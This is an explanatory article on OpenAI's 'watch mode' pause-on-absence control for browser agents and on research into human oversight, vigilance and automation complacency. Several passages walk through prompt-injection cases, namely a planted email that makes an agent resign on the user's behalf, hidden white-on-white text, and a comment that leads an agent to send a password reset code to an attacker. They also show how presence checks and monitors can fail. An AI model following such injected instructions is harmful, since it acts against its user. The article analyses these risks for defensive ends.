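# Watch modes and human oversight of long-running AI agents

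## What is watch mode, and what was it built to prevent?

Watch mode is a safety setting for AI agents that OpenAI introduced in January 2025. While an agent works on a website that OpenAI treats as sensitive, such as the user's email, the software checks for signs that the user is still there and halts the work if the user goes idle or leaves the page. The general rule, pause on absence, is that work continues only while the system detects a user.

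An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal through many actions, such as clicking, typing, running code or sending messages. An agent asked about dinner may open a grocer's website, fill a basket and go to the checkout, where a chatbot would write a recipe. Watch mode first appeared in Operator, an agent that worked in its own remote browser. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for the launch, the model worked from screenshots and used the same buttons, menus and text fields as people do. It could therefore use most of the web and make most of the errors a person can make there.

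A user can follow such work live or afterwards. Activity narration is running text from the agent or its interface that describes what the agent is doing and why. The action log, also called a trace, is the stored record of the agent's steps, including its reasoning text, tool calls (requests to other software) and screenshots. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue on an MIT website, lists a visible trace of reasoning and actions for Operator's successor, and a control that lets the user stop the agent at any time. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, screenshots and browsing history stay in the user's conversation until the user deletes them, but the compliance logs for organisations contain only the conversation, without the individual actions.

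The open web also exposes agents to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads so that it will act against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such attack, found by an AI model that OpenAI had trained to search for them. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with an order to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email, follows the order, and resigns on the user's behalf.

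A person watching the screen may be unable to see the planted text, because attackers can write it in white on a white background (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). The person would then have to notice its effect, in this case a letter that nobody asked for.

### One email task, step by step

Suppose a user asks Operator to delete every email under the "GitHub Notifications" label of a Gmail account, one of the sample requests in the Operator card.

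Watch mode turns on when Operator opens a sensitive site such as mail.google.com. OpenAI thinks mistakes can do more harm in email because the agent might accidentally share private information. The company gives examples of sensitive sites but no complete list, and it does not describe how the software recognises them.

Watch mode needs a presence signal, which is whatever the system takes as proof that someone is there. In Operator, a user could fail the check by becoming inactive or navigating away from the page. OpenAI does not specify how long a user must go without activity to count as inactive, or whether a single mouse movement restarts the timer.

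If the user opens another tab to read the news while Operator is still selecting messages, Operator pauses. When the user returns, they see a warning that mail.google.com handles sensitive data, a suggestion to enlarge the view of Operator's browser, and two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". A user who clicks "Monitor task" is in effect promising to watch, and Operator resumes.

Just before deleting the emails, Operator stops again, says it has selected them, and asks whether to proceed. This stop is an approval request, and it happens even if the user never looked away.

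### Three versions, January to October 2025

OpenAI kept watch mode in two later products and changed the rule each time. In July 2025, it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and access connected services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how the mode worked there. In October, OpenAI released Atlas, a full web browser with ChatGPT built in, which it presented in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

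| | Operator | ChatGPT agent | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 23 January 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 21 October 2025 |
| Where the agent works | A remote browser | A remote browser and other tools | The user's own browser |
| What switches the mode on | Certain sites, such as email or financial services | A sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account | Specific sensitive sites, such as financial institutions |
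| What pauses the work | The user becomes inactive or leaves the page | The user becomes inactive or leaves the ChatGPT conversation | The user moves away from the sensitive tab |
| How long the mode lasts | OpenAI does not specify | The rest of the run | OpenAI ties it to the tab |

Users of ChatGPT agent had to supervise for the longest time, because once the agent entered a sensitive context, watch mode stayed on "for the rest of the trajectory", meaning the rest of the run. OpenAI said tasks usually took 5 to 30 minutes, so if the agent opened the mailbox in the second minute, the user could have to watch for nearly half an hour, much of it while the agent was on harmless pages.

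OpenAI gives no reason for this rule, but it fits a kind of attack that OpenAI describes on its help page. An agent looking for a restaurant reads a malicious comment on a web page, with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to the attacker's site. The agent sends the code after leaving the inbox, so a watch mode that ended when the agent left would not cover that step.

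As OpenAI describes it, watch mode in Atlas has a weaker check that the user is present. OpenAI writes, in its account of its defences against prompt injection, that the user must have the tab active and that the agent pauses if the user moves away from it. The description no longer mentions inactivity, so, read literally, a user who leaves the bank's tab open and goes to make coffee would still meet the rule. OpenAI also made a stronger claim for the mode, having written in July that it was "intended to require" supervision and then, for Atlas, that the rule "ensures" users stay aware and in control.

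### What OpenAI's products do in late 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI still told users in *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* that Atlas would pause on sites such as banks to make sure they were watching. It then withdrew both products that had watch mode, Atlas and ChatGPT agent. It set 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser has been discontinued. By September, OpenAI had also added a notice to the ChatGPT agent help page that the product was no longer available, but the old paragraph on watch mode remained further down, where a reader could easily take it for current.

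The replacement is ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026 for longer tasks. OpenAI advertises it as keeping tasks moving wherever the user is, and its cloud browser nearly reverses the old rule. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, tasks could continue after the user left, but only on public pages, and they stopped if a site required a sign-in. By late 2026 OpenAI had extended the cloud browser to signed-in sites. A user can start a task, close the computer and turn off the phone, and the work continues until ChatGPT needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI does not mention watch mode in its instructions.

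The change is large, but its exact reach is unclear because OpenAI does not list which signed-in sites the cloud browser supports, and some email or banking tasks may run into other limits. OpenAI's own examples include reconciling invoices and updating records in accounting software. Instead of requiring the user to be present throughout, OpenAI relies on checks at particular moments. ChatGPT asks for approval before it visits a new website, though users can make this approval automatic. A second model inspects sign-in requests for phishing, and ChatGPT asks for approval before payments, bookings and other steps that are hard to reverse.

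OpenAI's other current agents follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a page that the user and ChatGPT can both see, but it doesn't mention a pause when the user looks elsewhere. The shared workplace agents in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* run in the cloud and keep working when their users are away. Judging by this documentation, watch mode ended with the products it belonged to.

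The closest equivalent from another developer is Anthropic's browser inside the desktop app for its Claude models. Anthropic describes Claude clicking and typing in a side panel "while you watch". The app has to stay open and online for this, even though the session runs in the cloud, but that requirement can be met with nobody at the computer.

The resemblance is looser for Google and Microsoft. Google has built its Gemini model into the Chrome browser, and Microsoft has published Magentic-UI, a browser agent that its developers present as a step towards keeping a human in the loop. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems, including Magentic-UI and Google's coding agent Jules. Its discussion of watch mode cites only OpenAI's two agents and Gumbo, a research system that filters sensitive information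 out of what it captures from a user's screen. This is weak evidence that pausing when the user is away was rare in 2025, and it does not prove that Google or Microsoft never used it.

### Mistakes, injections and harmful requests

OpenAI grouped Operator's risks by whether the model, the website or the user might be "misaligned", meaning acting in ways it shouldn't.

OpenAI first introduced watch mode to address the risk that a misaligned model makes a mistake, such as buying the wrong product or emailing the wrong person. Watch mode suits this risk because such mistakes show on the screen and the user knows what the task was. The ChatGPT agent card widened this risk category to include cases where the agent fails to ask for confirmation when it should. In those cases watch mode is a backstop, because a user who is watching can at least object if the agent goes straight to "send".

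A misaligned website attacks through prompt injection, and OpenAI's test results show why it wanted more than one defence. It tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The model succumbed in 62% of them without protection and in 23% after training. A newer Operator model reduced this to 20% (OpenAI, 2025). ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of the cases that testers devised for its visual browser, but resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to retrieve data for the attacker. OpenAI notes that these results cover the model alone, without the surrounding safeguards.

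Those safeguards include a monitor, a separate model that checks the agent's screen and pauses the run when it detects a possible injection. To the user this may look much like watch mode, since the task stops and a warning appears, but watch mode responds to the user's behavior rather than to something on the page. OpenAI described watch mode as a modest defense against injections, one of several "speed bumps" for attackers.

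A misaligned user asks for something harmful, such as help with fraud. It is hard to see how watch mode would help here, because the person it keeps at the screen is the one who wants the harm done. In the May 2025 addendum, OpenAI listed watch mode only against mistakes and injections. In the July card, it listed the mode against all three risks but didn't explain how it would work against misaligned users. OpenAI may have reasoned that fraudsters can do less if they have to sit in front of every run, but in May it had assigned the job of deterring large-scale abuse to rate limits.

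### Takeover mode and approval requests

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes watch mode alongside two other controls, and writers have since mixed them up. In takeover mode, the user operates the agent's browser directly, for example to type a password or card number. In an approval request, which OpenAI calls a confirmation, the agent stops and asks the user to allow a specific action. In watch mode, the agent works without needing approval but halts if the user is absent.

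Fortune (2025) described watch mode as a feature that makes users explicitly confirm sensitive actions such as sending messages or making payments, but that is an approval request. An approval request protects the user only when the model recognises an action as important. Watch mode covers what the agent does between those requests, such as typing private details into a form without asking, but only if the user is watching the screen.

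Feng and colleagues confuse watch mode with takeover mode when they write that OpenAI's agents stop taking screenshots once watch mode begins. OpenAI promises this for takeover mode, during which Operator does not collect or screenshot what the user enters. It repeated the promise for ChatGPT agent, which stops taking screenshots while the user controls the browser. The agents' design also suggests that screenshots continue in watch mode, because the agents read web pages through screenshots and without them could not do the work the user is meant to supervise.

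The slip changes the mode's apparent purpose. Feng and colleagues present it mainly as a way to keep agents from capturing sensitive data, but OpenAI built it so that someone would be there when an agent did something wrong with a sensitive account. The rest of their passage still holds. They identify a trade-off in the trigger, which leaves users unprotected if it misses sensitive pages and interrupts their work if it fires too often. They also warn that people who have to watch may grow complacent or stop paying attention, as Tesla drivers can even with their hands on the wheel.

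### The missing figure, and one trial

OpenAI has measured its approval requests and found, for instance, that Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. But neither system card gives any figures for watch mode, such as how often it paused a run, how often users came back and resumed, or how often someone watching stopped a mistake.

Later documents do not supply the missing information. In the May 2025 addendum, OpenAI updated its confirmation rate but listed watch mode without a number. In its December 2025 post on hardening Atlas, it did not mention the mode, even when it advised users to limit signed-in access, read confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions. The 2026 help pages add nothing on the subject.

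The closest thing to a result is a remark in the Operator card. After OpenAI reviewed the injection tests by hand, one truly concerning example remained. The monitor had caught it, and it was "also covered by watch mode". This means watch mode would have been on, but OpenAI does not report testing whether a user at the screen would have noticed the attack.

Simon Willison, a programmer outside OpenAI, tried watch mode the day after Atlas came out. He had just read a description of it by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Willison reports sending the agent to GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and to an online banking site. Neither site seemed to trigger watch mode, and Atlas kept navigating even after he switched to another application.

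There are at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may not have classed either site as sensitive, which would be odd for the bank but not for GitHub, since OpenAI had used financial institutions as its example of sensitive sites. Or the software may have checked only whether the user changed tabs. Willison switched to another application, which could have left the bank's tab active in Atlas. He does not mention the alert that Stuckey said would appear on sensitive sites, which slightly favours the first explanation.

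Willison's trial shows that in the first days of Atlas, users could not assume the agent would pause on a bank's website. He tried only two sites on one day, which is too few to estimate a failure rate, and OpenAI may have changed the trigger afterwards. Willison thought the idea was reasonable in theory but wanted to see it in action before counting it as a meaningful protection.

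## When is a person meaningfully in the loop?

Suppose watch mode works as OpenAI describes it, and a user has asked an agent to pay an electricity bill from a signed-in bank account. The bank's tab is active and the user is in front of it, but the pages change faster than the user can read them, and the activity narration includes little beyond "Continuing with the payment". The software detects a user, so the agent continues. Whether the user is overseeing the agent depends on what oversight requires. There are two detailed accounts of what it requires, one centred on the person and the other on the whole arrangement of people and machines.

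### Four conditions for the person watching

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It calls an overseer effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone whose stop button doesn't work. The user at the bank has a working stop control, so they have causal power until the payment goes out. How useful that control is depends on whether the software aborts at once or finishes the current step first, a distinction Feng and colleagues raise about interrupting agents. If the current step is "confirm payment", finishing it first means the payment goes out anyway.

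Epistemic access means understanding the situation well enough to act well in it, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to reduce the risk, not perfect knowledge. The user here doesn't have even that much. They know where the stop button is but can't tell when to press it, because a payment to the wrong company looks the same to them as a payment to the right one.

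Self-control means that the person can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues count the ability to stay attentive as part of this. In their example, a person supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles, and the job is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off. They consider such oversight ineffective, which implies that the job is as much at fault as the worker. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to interface design, also treats staying attentive as part of self-control. The user at the bank may well meet this condition in the first minute but not in the twentieth.

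Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. The user wants the right company to get the money, but also wants the bill dealt with. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a hiring manager who must guard against unfair rankings but also invite only the best candidates. With agents the conflict is built in because the same person uses the system for their own goal and supervises it, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out.

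An effective overseer must meet all four conditions, so the user at the bank, who more or less meets three of them, doesn't qualify. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and use "effective" to mean effective enough in the context, but they don't specify how much is enough. A presence signal doesn't show that any of the four conditions is met. A tab can be active when the stop button is broken, or when the user is confused, distracted or dishonest.

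### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Many states and scholars had agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough, borrowing the example of an operator whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. They set two necessary conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

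Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. A correct result doesn't prove this, because the system must also be one that would have acted differently if the facts or the reasons had been different. For example, an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies was in fact detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

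In the bank example, the test is what the agent would have done with a different bill. If it paid the right company but would also have paid a forged invoice with a changed account number, it does not track the user's reasons, and the correct payment was partly luck. Prompt injection is a clearer failure because the agent then acts on an attacker's reasons instead of the user's.

An agent could meet this condition while the user sleeps, and having the user watch doesn't guarantee that it will. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can be in control without being close to the action in space or time. The relevant reasons may even be those of designers or legislators instead of the operator.

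Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that reasons do not always favour a single action. For example, an agent booking travel may have to choose between a cheap flight with a stop and a more expensive direct one for a traveller who has no settled preference. Then there is no right choice for the agent to track, so a watcher has no error to catch. The objection matters less when an agent pays the wrong company, which anyone would consider a mistake.

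Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The user at the bank probably understands their responsibility, since it is their account, but doesn't understand what the agent is doing. An engineer at the developer may understand the agent far better.

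To meet the tracing condition, the same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does both. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take care of its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Watch mode could produce the same split. OpenAI had measured how often its agents followed injected instructions, but a user who clicked "Monitor task" took on the duty to watch, quite possibly without having seen those figures.

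Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that pilots should check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty, and that designers should make that check possible. A user of an agent can decide in advance which accounts to sign in to, but they could not check whether watch mode would cover a given site, because OpenAI never published a complete list of covered sites.

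The four conditions are better suited to the narrower question of whether a person would notice and stop a mistake. A person is meaningfully in the loop if, while an error can still be stopped, they are paying attention, can recognise the error, and are able and willing to act. Tracking and tracing help to judge whether it was reasonable to give that person the job.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

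The EU's AI Act sets a similar standard. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy these systems to ensure their overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14(4) lists five things an overseer should be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. The middle column shows how Sterz and colleagues match them to their own conditions, and the last column illustrates what each would mean for someone supervising the bank payment.

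| The overseer should be able to | Matching condition | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | Know that the agent can obey text planted in an invoice |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control | Check the payee even after twenty correct payments |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Tell a draft payment from a completed one |
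| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control | Cancel the payment and make it by hand |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Causal power, self-control | Stop the run without leaving a payment half made |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking it oneself. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the article singles out this bias when exhaustion, motivation and other psychological factors also matter. The article calls for awareness of the bias, but awareness may not eliminate it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

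The list also covers understanding a system's output but not its input, which Sterz and colleagues noticed before browser agents were common. The omission is serious for these agents because prompt injections arrive in the input. More broadly, Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks specify what overseers must be able to do but give little attention to whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

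The duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are either stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, the evaluation of workers and access to education, or systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act has no entry for browser agents, so their status has to be inferred from its categories. A consumer agent that shops, sorts email or pays a household bill would not normally be high-risk, because none of those uses is listed. A company that used the same agent to screen job applicants could well bring it within the rules.

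Even then, the legal duties would fall on the provider and the deployer, not on the person at the screen, whom the rules are supposed to equip. The European Parliament proposed the word "deployer" so that readers would not confuse the organisation with the end user.

The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation.

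### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and argues that they share two flaws.

The first flaw is that people cannot reliably do what the policies require of them. London police who oversaw a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the risk scores they receive, but this typically makes their decisions worse, for instance when they detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Explaining how an algorithm works has not solved the problem, and in some experiments it increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

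The second flaw follows from the first. If a rule permits a faulty system only if a human oversees it, but the human cannot correct the system, the rule makes the system acceptable without making it safer. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing if judges kept their discretion. He argues that if the court would not accept the score without human oversight, it had little evidence for accepting it with oversight.

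The rule also shifts blame to the people who rely on a system's output. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use such a system were more responsible than the officers who relied on it.

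The argument applies fairly directly to watch mode. If an agent is too unreliable to use a bank account alone, adding a user who can't follow its work doesn't make it reliable. The user's presence may still make the product easier to release, and to defend after something goes wrong. But Green's evidence comes from a harder task than most agent users face. A judge with a risk score has to assess a prediction about what a defendant will do, whereas a user watching an agent make a payment knows which company they meant to pay. If the screen shows the payee clearly and for long enough, the user should find it much easier to notice a wrong one.

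Defenders of weak oversight can reply that it still prevents some harm and makes somebody responsible. They have evidence for the first claim. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators identified errors by automated systems. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also says that how far better training and design could improve oversight is an open empirical question.

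The part about responsibility is weaker. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that the law can sometimes hold a person liable on the basis of simple causal control. Moral responsibility takes more. According to Sterz and colleagues, it requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an overseer who lacks any of these is not morally responsible, regardless of the terms of service. Kozlovski makes the same point about the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Arbitrarily naming the safety driver as the responsible person does not satisfy the tracing condition. The driver needs suitable training, and the car has to make it feasible for the driver to act on that responsibility.

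People with little real say over what an agent does may not feel responsible for it. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight involving a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This result is about what people felt and does not settle who was to blame, but it suggests that developers cannot count on such users to feel a sense of duty.

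Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that government agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, and then show with experiments that people can oversee it. Agencies would test laypeople in a laboratory, then practitioners, and keep monitoring after adoption. The public would have to review and approve an agency's case before the agency could use the system. For watch mode, the equivalent would be a trial measuring how often users at the screen stopped a mistake, a figure OpenAI never published.

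### A calculation with invented numbers

How much harm weak oversight stops depends on a chain of events, each of which has to happen before the next one can help. For an agent run that contains an error, and that the agent completes unless someone stops it, the chance of a catch is

**presence × attention × recognition × timely action**

Presence is the chance that the user is at the screen when the error occurs. Attention is the chance that a user who is present is watching. Recognition is the chance that a user who is watching realises something is wrong, and timely action is the chance that a user who realises this stops the agent before the harm is done. Attention corresponds roughly to self-control, recognition to epistemic access, and timely action to causal power. We assume the user has fitting intentions.

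Suppose, using made-up values, that presence is 0.5, attention 0.5, recognition 0.4 and timely action 0.7. The user would then catch 7% of errors (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.07).

Now the developer adds a pause on absence that works perfectly, so presence rises to 1. If nothing else changes, the user catches 14%. But if being made to stay halves the user's attention to 0.25, the user catches 7% again.

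Attention could halve in this way without any change of habit. Before the pause, the users who were present had chosen to stay, and they watched half the time. If they continue to do so, while the people the pause now keeps at the screen read their phones, average attention across all runs is 0.25 and the extra presence brings no benefit.

The more often users are already present, the less the pause can add. If they were already there for 90% of errors, raising presence to 1 would increase catches by only about a ninth, and a 10% fall in attention would cancel the gain. Recognition and timely action also limit the benefit, because even a user who is always present and attentive would catch only 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, of errors. Doubling recognition to 0.8, with presence left at 0.5, would raise catches from 7% to 14%, the same improvement as the perfect pause.

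The pause also prevents unattended action, a benefit the formula leaves out. Suppose 100 runs would each contain one error. Without a pause, users catch 7 errors and 93 go through. With a pause and halved attention, users still catch 7% of the errors in the runs that continue. But if the agent pauses before the error in 20 runs and the user never comes back, only 80 runs continue. Users then catch between 5 and 6 errors, and about 74 go through.

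The agent takes a fifth fewer harmful actions than before, but leaves 20 tasks unfinished. The reduction comes entirely from the agent doing less work, because the users at the screen are no better at catching its mistakes.

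## What happens to attention when a machine is usually right?

The calculation above used invented values for attention, but psychologists have been measuring how well people keep watching since the 1940s, in tests with radar displays, gauges and images of luggage. They found several reasons people miss faults, and pausing the agent when the person overseeing it is absent addresses only some of them.

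### Long watches and rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. *Workload Transition*, a report for the US National Research Council, describes them as well trained and motivated, yet they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

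Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes a test in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one per second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times each half hour at irregular intervals. The 25 people in the main group missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did only slightly worse after that.

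The vigilance decrement is the fall in people's detection of rare signals the longer they keep watch. Distraction by other tasks can't explain it, because Mackworth's volunteers had no other tasks. They did better with shorter sessions, breaks and feedback on their results, and for a short time with amphetamines.

Most ChatGPT agent runs took no more than half an hour, so they would have ended before the drop that Mackworth measured. But even in the first half hour, his volunteers missed about one signal in six, although they knew exactly what to look for and got a signal every two or three minutes on average. Someone supervising an agent may go through dozens of runs without an error and can't know what the next error will look like. The timing may not carry over, though, because watching an agent work in your own inbox is more interesting than watching a blank dial.

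Rarity also makes people miss things when each search takes only seconds. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had 12 people do a simulated baggage-screening task, looking for tools in cluttered images of overlapping, half-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The usual explanation, which Cox (2026) summarises in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that people who seldom find a target want stronger evidence before reporting one and also stop searching sooner.

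Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), 20 young adults searched for tools among other objects and pressed one key for "present" or another for "absent". Half of them also had a third key that reversed their previous answer. When 2% of the images contained a tool, people without the correction key missed 31% of the tools. People with it missed 27% before corrections and 10% after, so in many cases they had seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit.

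If people supervising agents make the same kind of slip, a short delay before an email is sent could give them time to correct some of these slips. But the people in this experiment took under three seconds per image on average, over 1,400 images. A user reading a payment page at their own speed is less likely to slip in this way, and more likely to miss an error because they don't recognise it.

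Haste may not fully explain missed targets, even in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers later tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection was inserting bursts of images with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff argued that slowing people down may not have helped because timing themselves to avoid a penalty for speed distracted them.

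Professional training doesn't remove the effect either. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that screeners fresh from training also missed rare targets. Detection seems to depend on how often each particular kind of target appears. In a smartphone game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

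That pattern is worrying for prompt injection. A user who has seen an agent put the wrong product in a basket several times may become good at spotting wrong products but still overlook an email that an attacker tricked the agent into sending, because they have never seen that happen.

### When there is other work to do

People usually give an agent a task so they can do something else. Automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less when it has usually worked, depends heavily on that other work.

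*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator, in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, people steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched a set of gauges and dealt with malfunctions. People were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 56% or about 88%. For others, the share switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

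After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose routine varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. The constant group included people whose routine handled barely more than half of the malfunctions, so predictable reliability was enough to make people complacent, even when the routine missed almost half.

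When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. This is probably the best evidence in this literature for watch mode. An agent that stops whenever its user opens another tab removes one competing task, and a user with nothing else to do may watch it quite well.

Relying on this has two problems. The software can't remove competing tasks it doesn't detect, such as a phone or a conversation. The people in the simulator also had a failure to find every few minutes. Mackworth's volunteers also had no competing tasks, but they still got worse when the signals were faint and the watch was long.

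Experience does not seem to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and Green later found the same.

Training does help somewhat when it lets people see the machine fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some students saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong, which is more like a notice that an agent "can make mistakes". Those who had seen the aid fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely, and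 the training did not reliably stop students from acting on a wrong diagnosis.

### Why taking over is hard

A person may notice that something is wrong and still not know what to do. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of understanding a situation and taking over after automation has been doing the work.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes an experiment in which people chose routes in a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules. At the lowest level of help, people made every decision themselves. At the middle levels, the system advised them or acted unless they objected. At the highest level, the system decided and they watched. Then the system failed, and people had to carry on alone.

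People with less situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening and what it implies) took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control people had kept strongly affected their awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, since people watching a decision being made don't have to work out the situation as they would to make it themselves.

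The drawback in this experiment was slower decisions. A navigator may have a few seconds to spare, but a user whose agent is about to confirm a payment may not, and then a slow decision amounts to a missed error. A pause gives the user as much time as they want, but only if it comes before the harmful step. Watch mode pauses when the user leaves, which has no particular connection to when the agent makes a mistake.

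Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why this problem tends to get worse as machines improve.

Designers regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. Routine work is easiest to automate because they can specify it in advance. That leaves the operator, whom they considered too unreliable for routine work, to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate, monitor the machine, and take over in the abnormal cases where it fails.

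Operators need skill and an up-to-date picture of the process to handle an abnormal case, and they used to get both from routine work. Without that work, their physical skills deteriorate, their knowledge becomes harder to recall, and they have to work out what is happening from scratch while the problem develops. Even an expert may lose much of their expertise after years of only monitoring. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant still have skills from running it by hand, which later operators will never have the chance to learn. More reliable automation gives operators fewer chances to practise, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

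She also argued that if a company uses a computer because it decides faster than people or considers more factors, a person can't check in real time that each decision is right. They can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable. This point applies closely to monitoring AI agents.

It is debatable how much of this applies to household users. Someone who lets an agent pay their bills for a year will probably remember which company supplies their electricity, but they could easily lose track of what they normally pay, when the bill is due and which account it is paid from. They would need those details to spot a forged invoice. The argument applies almost unchanged to programmers, since reviewing code draws on the skill of writing it.

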